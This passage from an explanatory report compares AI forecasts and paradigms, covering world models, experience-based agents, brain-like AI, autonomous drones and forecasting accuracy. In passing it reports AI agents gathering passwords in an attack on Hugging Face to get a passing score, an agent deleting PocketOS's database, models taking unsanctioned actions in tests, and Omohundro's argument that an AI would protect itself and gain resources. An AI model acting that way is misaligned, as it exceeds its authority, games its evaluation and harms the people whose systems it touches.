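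LeCun's argument is partly about data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in around 10¹⁴ bytes by sight alone. A large language model learns from about the same amount of data in text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. LeCun concludes that text provides too little information about the physical world. He wants systems that learn a *world model*, which predicts how a situation will change if the system acts, and that make these predictions in summary instead of pixel by pixel.

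Such a system plans by searching for the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₙ that give the lowest value of

*G*(*s*ₙ) + Σₜ *H*(*s*ₜ), with *s*ₜ = *P*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ)

Here *P* is the learned world model, *s*ₜ is its summary of the situation after step *t*, *G* measures how far the last situation is from the goal, and *H* is a penalty for breaking a guardrail on the way. LeCun considers this safer than a language model because the system cannot act without checking its plan against the guardrails. The design is close to Weld and Etzioni's 1994 proposal, but with a learned model instead of a hand-written one. It has a similar weakness, since a guardrail protects only against effects the model predicts.

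Meta's V-JEPA 2, a 2025 model that LeCun worked on, is an early version. It learned from more than a million hours of video and then from 62 hours of robot recordings. In laboratories that were not in its training data, it picked up unfamiliar objects and put them down elsewhere in 65 to 80 percent of attempts. That is impressive for so little robot data, but the model is still far from a capable agent.

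LeCun's forecast is especially valuable because it has a deadline. It fails if language models are still at the center of the most capable systems in January 2030. Nearly two of his five years have passed, and so far developments have gone against him, since language-model agents are doing work he thought would need a different design. The slow progress of robot hands, though, supports his forecast.

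The rules would probably miss his kind of system for some time. V-JEPA 2 has about 1.2 billion parameters, so by the usual estimate it would have to process more than 10¹⁵ pieces of video to reach the European threshold. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model as general-purpose mainly if it can generate language, or images and video from text, and a world model may do neither. New York's law would also exclude a young company with hardly any revenue.

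### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go program, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, expect the important systems to learn mostly from what happens when they act. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argued that high-quality human data is running out and can't take a machine beyond what people already know. They described agents that learn over years instead of in short conversations, and that get their rewards from the world, such as a user's heart rate or an exam result, rather than from a person's opinion of an answer. Their main example, DeepMind's AlphaProof, started from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated 100 million more by trial and error.

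Sutton went further in September 2025, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that someone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence, and that language is a thin layer on top. This view is close to the one Brooks held in 1990. But Silver and Sutton don't think experience has to be physical, and they give agents that use computers as examples.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" warns that an agent pursuing long-term goals on its own gives people fewer chances to step in, and that one that has moved away from human data may be harder to understand. It also describes two protections. People could change what the agent is rewarded for when it upsets them, and physical experience takes time, since even a brilliant agent has to wait for the results of a drug trial. The second protection does not apply to software, where an agent can get millions of results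 in a day.

Silver and Sutton have been partly right so far. Much of the 2026 agents' persistence came from reinforcement learning, which also seems to have led some of them to chase a score. But those agents were first pretrained on human text, and Silver and Sutton's stronger claim is that experience will come to dwarf human text. That claim would look wrong if systems that start from human writing kept beating those that learn nearly everything for themselves.

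American and European rules count the compute used for reinforcement learning, so an agent that practiced enough before release would cross the thresholds. The rules are poorly suited to an agent that learns for years after release. The European total covers compute used to improve a model before deployment, so a company might sell the agent while it is well below the threshold and leave it to improve in customers' offices. A perplexity limit would hardly apply, because little of such an agent's ability would come from predicting text.

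### Small and brain-like

Compute thresholds would fail most badly if Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, is right. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argued that language models will not become the truly dangerous kind of AI, but that a future approach resembling the human brain's learning algorithms will. He thinks there is a fairly simple core of intelligence that nobody has found yet. Once someone finds it, getting from unimpressive results to a system far beyond people could take very little further research and far less computation than language models need. A single gaming graphics card might be enough to run the system.

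His main evidence is that humans invented language, mathematics and industry without a body of text on these subjects to imitate. He sees language models as drawing on what people have already worked out.

The figures make his claim about computation plausible. In a 2020 review of the evidence for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain. Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, so matching a brain's activity from birth to adulthood would take roughly 6 × 10²³ operations. The European threshold is about 16 times that number, and California's is about 160 times. By this estimate, much less computation than either threshold can be enough for human intelligence, but engineers may not find a method that needs so little. The estimate also leaves out the computation it would take to replace evolution's work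 in producing the brain's starting design.

Byrnes expects trouble from such a system because it would pursue whatever its built-in rewards favored, and nobody knows how to write rewards that produce something like human kindness. He considers language models comparatively tame because they copy people's habits, but that reassurance has looked weaker since July 2026.

The strongest evidence against Byrnes so far is the new mathematics. A system that only recombines what people know should not have been able to help prove the Riemann hypothesis. Byrnes can answer that proofs are easy to check, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and that founding a new science is different. That answer would fail if language-model agents ran a research program for years without help and opened up a new field. The positive half of his forecast is harder to test. He predicts that the dangerous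 approach will look irrelevant until shortly before it works, so a decade without visible progress would not count against him. This is a flaw in the forecast, but it isn't evidence that the forecast is false.

No compute threshold would cover his system. The Commission could in principle designate it, but only if somebody knew about it and it was already on the market. California's law would not apply even if the system's inventors described it in public.

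### Machines that already kill

People who work on autonomous weapons argue that these weapons already exist, though not all of them claim that the weapons are the greatest danger from AI. In May 2025 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called weapons that take lives without human control "morally repugnant" and repeated his call for a binding treaty by 2026.

Drones that steer themselves for the last part of a flight, when jamming cuts off the pilot, need little computation because they use small vision models that run on cheap chips. Bondar's 2025 study of Ukraine for the Center for Strategic and International Studies found that these drones hit their targets 70 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 percent without self-steering. Such a drone pursues a goal, adjusts as the target moves, and can kill the wrong person against its owner's wishes. Under a literal reading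 of this report's definition, it arguably had dangerous agency before any language model did.

But its agency is very narrow. It cannot look for another route to its goal, recruit other drones or get around the people who launched it, and most of the killing it does is what its owners wanted. The two worries may also merge, since there is apparently interest in using frontier models in autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the US military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons, saying that frontier models were "simply not reliable enough".

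If this view is right, the first large loss of life from an AI system acting against its operators' wishes will involve a weapon or a robot. A comparable disaster that an agent caused entirely through software, such as the failure of a hospital network or a power grid, would count against the view. So would a long war in which autonomous weapons made no more mistakes than soldiers do.

Almost none of today's AI law would apply to the small models in drones. They are many orders of magnitude below the compute thresholds, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, regardless of how much compute it took to train them.

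## What the cases share, where they differ and how much they prove

By December 2026, events had tested six claims from the dispute between Brooks and his critics, some of them much more thoroughly than others.

| Claim | Who held it | Outcome by December 2026 | Confidence in the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No central model: a capable agent can do without a central description of the world | Brooks, against the builders of Shakey | Partly right. Genghis and the first Roomba managed without one, but robots that people wanted to send to particular places got maps. | High for robots; low for language models, because people disagree about what would count as a central model inside a network |
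| Situatedness: an agent must respond to the actual state of its surroundings | Brooks, Agre and Chapman; Etzioni agreed | Right. Language models became agents when developers let them read the results of their own commands. | High, but partly because the definition of agency requires it |
| Embodiment: an agent needs a physical body | Brooks | Wrong. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had none. | High |
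| Physical grounding: an intelligent system must get its knowledge from physical sensors | Brooks | Wrong as he stated it. Language models may still depend on the physical experience of the people whose writing they learned from. | High for the original claim, low for the weaker one |
| Reasoning comes last: it is simple to add once a machine can sense and move | Brooks; Kirsh disagreed | Wrong about the order. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis before any robot could do ordinary housework. | High for the order; none on whether reasoning would be simple to add to a robot that moves as well as an animal |
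| Software is enough: researchers can build a complete agent without a robot | Etzioni | Right | High for agency; moderate for dangerous agency, because the known damage has been modest |

The most confident verdicts are about claims that something is necessary, because one counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. For example, a single summer of break-ins showed that an agent doesn't need a body. The lessons people most want from this history are about what usually happens, and those need many cases to support them.

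### Three patterns and the cases that fit them worst

Each side in these disputes was partly right. Brooks was right about sensing but wrong about bodies. The symbolic camp underestimated how hard vision would be, though it was right about maps and plans. Etzioni's *Intelligence without Robots* fits this pattern worst, because its main claims, that AI research does not need robots and that software is a real environment, have both held up. Only the design of his softbots, which put a hand-written planner at the center, failed.

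Partial success is also likely by chance. If a person makes six independent claims, each with a 70 percent chance of being right, the chance that all six are right is 0.7⁶, or about 12 percent. The chance that all six are wrong is under 0.1 percent. About 88 percent of such people will therefore be partly right, whatever the subject.

The way the claims failed is more informative. Minsky and Papert's theorems about networks with one trainable layer still stand, but their guess that larger networks would be sterile was wrong. Brooks accurately described how robots like Shakey failed in busy surroundings, but by 2007 robots with central maps were driving in traffic. In both cases the critics correctly described the limits of existing systems but wrongly expected later systems to share them. LeCun's forecast that language models are a dead end is also about later systems, which is a weak reason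 to doubt it.

Where a system could act also mattered more than whether it had a body. The Japanese humanoid that Feigenbaum evaluated could climb stairs but had no goals. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database needed only an access token to do it. The self-steering drones in Ukraine fit this pattern worst, because they kill by flying into their targets.

This pattern is only a comparison of the setting with the body. The system's abilities and habits mattered too. All seven models in AISI's tests had internet access, but only two took unsanctioned actions.

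The third pattern is that the approach that produced dangerous agency was not at the center of the dispute. Neither Brooks nor his symbolic opponents were defending neural networks. The present case fits this pattern poorly, because language models were already the most debated approach in AI by 2025, and they carried out the break-ins in 2026. Someone who knew no history could have correctly forecast where dangerous agency would arise by watching the most debated approach.

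Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, suggest a useful test for patterns like these, which is to imagine that history had gone slightly differently and ask whether the pattern would still hold. The pattern about settings does well, because the first capable software agent could have done damage through a command line whatever method had produced it. The pattern about neglected approaches does badly, because without the video-game industry, graphics chips might have stayed expensive and neural networks might have remained neglected for another decade, leaving time for some other approach to produce the first capable agent.

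### How AI forecasts have turned out

Armstrong and colleagues applied such tests to five famous predictions, and in two of them expertise was a poor guide to accuracy. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop predicted a significant advance on problems such as language and abstraction if ten people worked on them for a summer. Its writers, including Marvin Minsky and Claude Shannon, had relevant experience and had divided the problem sensibly into parts. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, compared the field to alchemy. He argued that early successes would give way to unexpected difficulties, particularly with the ambiguity of language.

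Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the Dartmouth proposal deserved more trust by any reasonable standard of the time, yet Dreyfus's predictions turned out much better. Dreyfus was badly wrong, however, when he wrote that digital computers might be near their limit. Like Minsky and Papert, he mistook a good account of current difficulties for a limit on what would come later.

Predictions of when human-level AI would arrive were worse. Armstrong and colleagues drew on a collection of 257 AI predictions from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Excluding dates beyond 2100, the standard deviation of these dates was 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else. More than a third of the forecasters predicted that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were writing. Many of the predicted dates had not yet arrived, so the figures show disagreement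 more directly than error, but dates so far apart cannot all be nearly right.

People are also poor judges of their own records. Nine volunteers assessed 172 statements that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had made in 1999 about the world of 2009. In 42 percent of their assessments, they rated the statement true or weakly true, which Armstrong and colleagues thought impressive for such specific forecasts. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned put his score at 102 out of 108. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his model, which extends trends in computing, deserved more trust than his judgment. Brooks is much harder on himself than Kurzweil is, but he also judged his own record, including whether a taxi with remote helpers counted as driverless.

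Advances that depend on hard work are easier to date than advances that depend on a new idea. Armstrong and colleagues illustrated the second kind by asking how anyone could predict when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis. Twelve years later, on November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians ran several checkers on it and confirmed that the steps were valid.

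In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) asked experts when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, which include the Riemann hypothesis. Their median forecasts were 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. Many who gave low figures thought that language models fundamentally could not do it. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to another of the seven, the Navier-Stokes problem.

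The forecast for 2027 will still probably count as a success. The question followed the rules of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which recognizes a solution only after it has been published for two years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave 2027 only a 2 percent chance because of this rule, and gave 2030 a 40 percent chance. He read the question skillfully, but his forecast, like Brooks's "no earlier than" dates, shows that a forecaster can score well even when the event itself happens sooner than most people expected.

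The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a larger study, supports the same conclusion. It covers a 2022 tournament for 169 specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier contests. By the time of the report, 38 questions had been resolved, including four about AI benchmarks. On those four, the superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the specialists 24.6 percent. Individuals did no better than a simple rule that extends the current trend, although the median of the whole group was much more accurate than a typical member. The forecasters were not pessimistic about all technology, since they expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did.

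Recent forecasts of software agents may also have been too cautious. In spring 2026, experts estimated how long a programming task AI could complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. Task length was measured by the time a skilled person needs. The median estimate was 3.4 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by May 8, before the survey closed.

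The typical error, at least for software, has therefore shifted from expecting too much to expecting too little. Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) described repeated cycles of overconfidence and disappointment, and listed self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions among the technologies that had proved harder than expected. Five years later, driverless taxis and fluent chatbots were in use, but housekeeping robots were not. A forecaster who had learned from AI's first fifty years to discount every optimistic claim would have done worse after 2021. In July 2026 Brooks dropped the long tables of his 2018 forecasts, partly because many things had gone in directions nobody had expected.

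### Forecasts of ability and forecasts of danger

These studies mostly measure how well people predict what AI will be able to do. Whether a system causes harm also depends on what it can access, whether it exceeds its authority, and whether anyone stops it. There is less evidence that people can forecast those things.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes the answers of 421 people, many of them early in their careers and worried about catastrophe. Their median forecasts were nearly perfect on two of the five benchmarks and fairly close on two others. Their largest miss was on a hacking test, where they expected a score of 62 percent and the best model reached 82. OpenAI also raised its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which they had given only a 30 percent chance.

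Some forecasters had thought that companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. They were forecasting companies' decisions as well as AI's abilities. Forecasts of danger nearly always require both, as the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests showed.

The people who forecast abilities best don't agree about danger. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with views about threats to humanity's survival. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a similar result for biology. Participants predicted the outcome of a trial testing whether language models help people with laboratory work, then estimated the risk of a disastrous human-caused outbreak in 2028. The more accurate participants' risk estimates differed only slightly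 from those of the others. A good record on near-term questions is therefore little help in deciding whom to believe about danger, though neither study shows that good forecasters are wrong about it.

The older disputes provide even less evidence, because hardly anyone in them forecast danger. Weld and Etzioni did in 1994, describing the kind of accident that later happened at PocketOS. Steve Omohundro made another early forecast in 2008, arguing that an AI with an ordinary goal, such as playing chess well, would try to protect itself and gain resources because doing so helps with almost any goal. Armstrong and colleagues accepted that such an AI could behave this way, but thought further assumptions were needed to show that it very likely would.

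The attack on Hugging Face supports that division. Some agents gathered passwords and access to get a passing score, as the weak claim allows. Others refused to join them, which counts against the strong claim, at least for models like these. So two early forecasts of danger have done fairly well, but nobody has counted the forgotten ones.

### Why these disputes and not others

The whole comparison has a problem because it leaves out forgotten disputes. A dispute is more likely to become famous if the leading approach lost, because that makes a better story. Engineers have trained neural networks by backpropagation for forty years despite many proposed replacements, few of which are known outside the field. A list of famous disputes therefore makes leading approaches look less secure than they are.

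Hindsight adds to this, because people tend to believe that past events could not have gone otherwise and even misremember their own predictions as correct, as Armstrong and colleagues warn. When ALVINN, a neural network, steered a van in 1988, it was one of many clever programs that each did one thing. It is easy now to see it as an early sign of what was coming.

The cases are also not independent. Shakey's builders had given up on neural networks, Brooks was reacting to Shakey, and Etzioni was reacting to Brooks. An accident early on could therefore have affected all of them.

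### Updating an 80 percent forecast

An example with invented numbers shows how much these problems matter. Suppose someone is 80 percent confident that the next major danger from AI will come from scaled language models. For simplicity, assume that it will unless another approach takes the lead first. The history of AI can then change this person's confidence only by changing their view of how easily leading approaches are overtaken.

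Suppose the person considers two possibilities. If leads are *durable*, there is a 10 percent chance that the leading approach loses its place in the relevant period. If they are *fragile*, the chance is 50 percent. Giving the first possibility a probability of 75 percent and the second 25 percent produces the starting confidence:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.80

Now the person looks at three past cases and finds that the leader lost in two. Each loss is 0.5/0.1, or 5, times as likely if leads are fragile. The case in which the leader held on is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, times as likely. Bayes' rule multiplies the original odds of fragile to durable, 1 to 3, by these ratios:

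1/3 × 5 × 5 × 0.56 ≈ 4.6

At odds of 4.6 to 1, the probability that leads are fragile is about 82 percent. The person's confidence that language models are the source of danger falls to 0.18 × 0.9 + 0.82 × 0.5, or about 57 percent.

But this assumes the three cases are a fair sample. Suppose a dispute is five times as likely to become famous if the leader lost. Losses would then make up 83 percent of famous cases if leads are fragile, and 36 percent even if they are durable. A loss in a famous case would be only 2.3 times as likely if leads are fragile as if they are durable, so each loss would be much weaker evidence that leads are fragile.

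| Leaders that lost, out of three | Confidence if the cases are a fair sample | Confidence after correcting for fame |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 90% |
| 1 | 76% | 88% |
| 2 | 57% | 77% |
| 3 | 51% | 58% |

With two losses, the correction removes most of the effect, leaving the person at 77 percent, close to the original 80. The figures stay at or above 50 percent only because the example includes no chance of losing the lead higher than 50 percent.

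It is also unclear which row applies. Counting symbolic AI, behavior-based robotics and deep learning gives two losses, because deep learning has led since about 2012. Replacing deep learning with the perceptrons of the 1960s gives three. Behavior-based robotics might not belong on either list, since it led only among people who built mobile robots, and only for a few years.

The break-ins of 2026 are evidence in the other direction. If they are three times as likely in a world where language models will cause the next major danger as in one where the models won't, the probability rises from 57 percent back to 80. But if someone's original 80 percent already took the break-ins into account, this update would count them twice.

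The durable and fragile possibilities may both be true of the same field over different periods. If leads last 20 years on average and their chance of ending is the same every year, the chance that one ends within two years is about 10 percent, and within 14 years about 50 percent. Someone could then be 90 percent confident that language models will be the source of a major danger if it arrives in 2028, but only 50 percent confident if it arrives in 2040.
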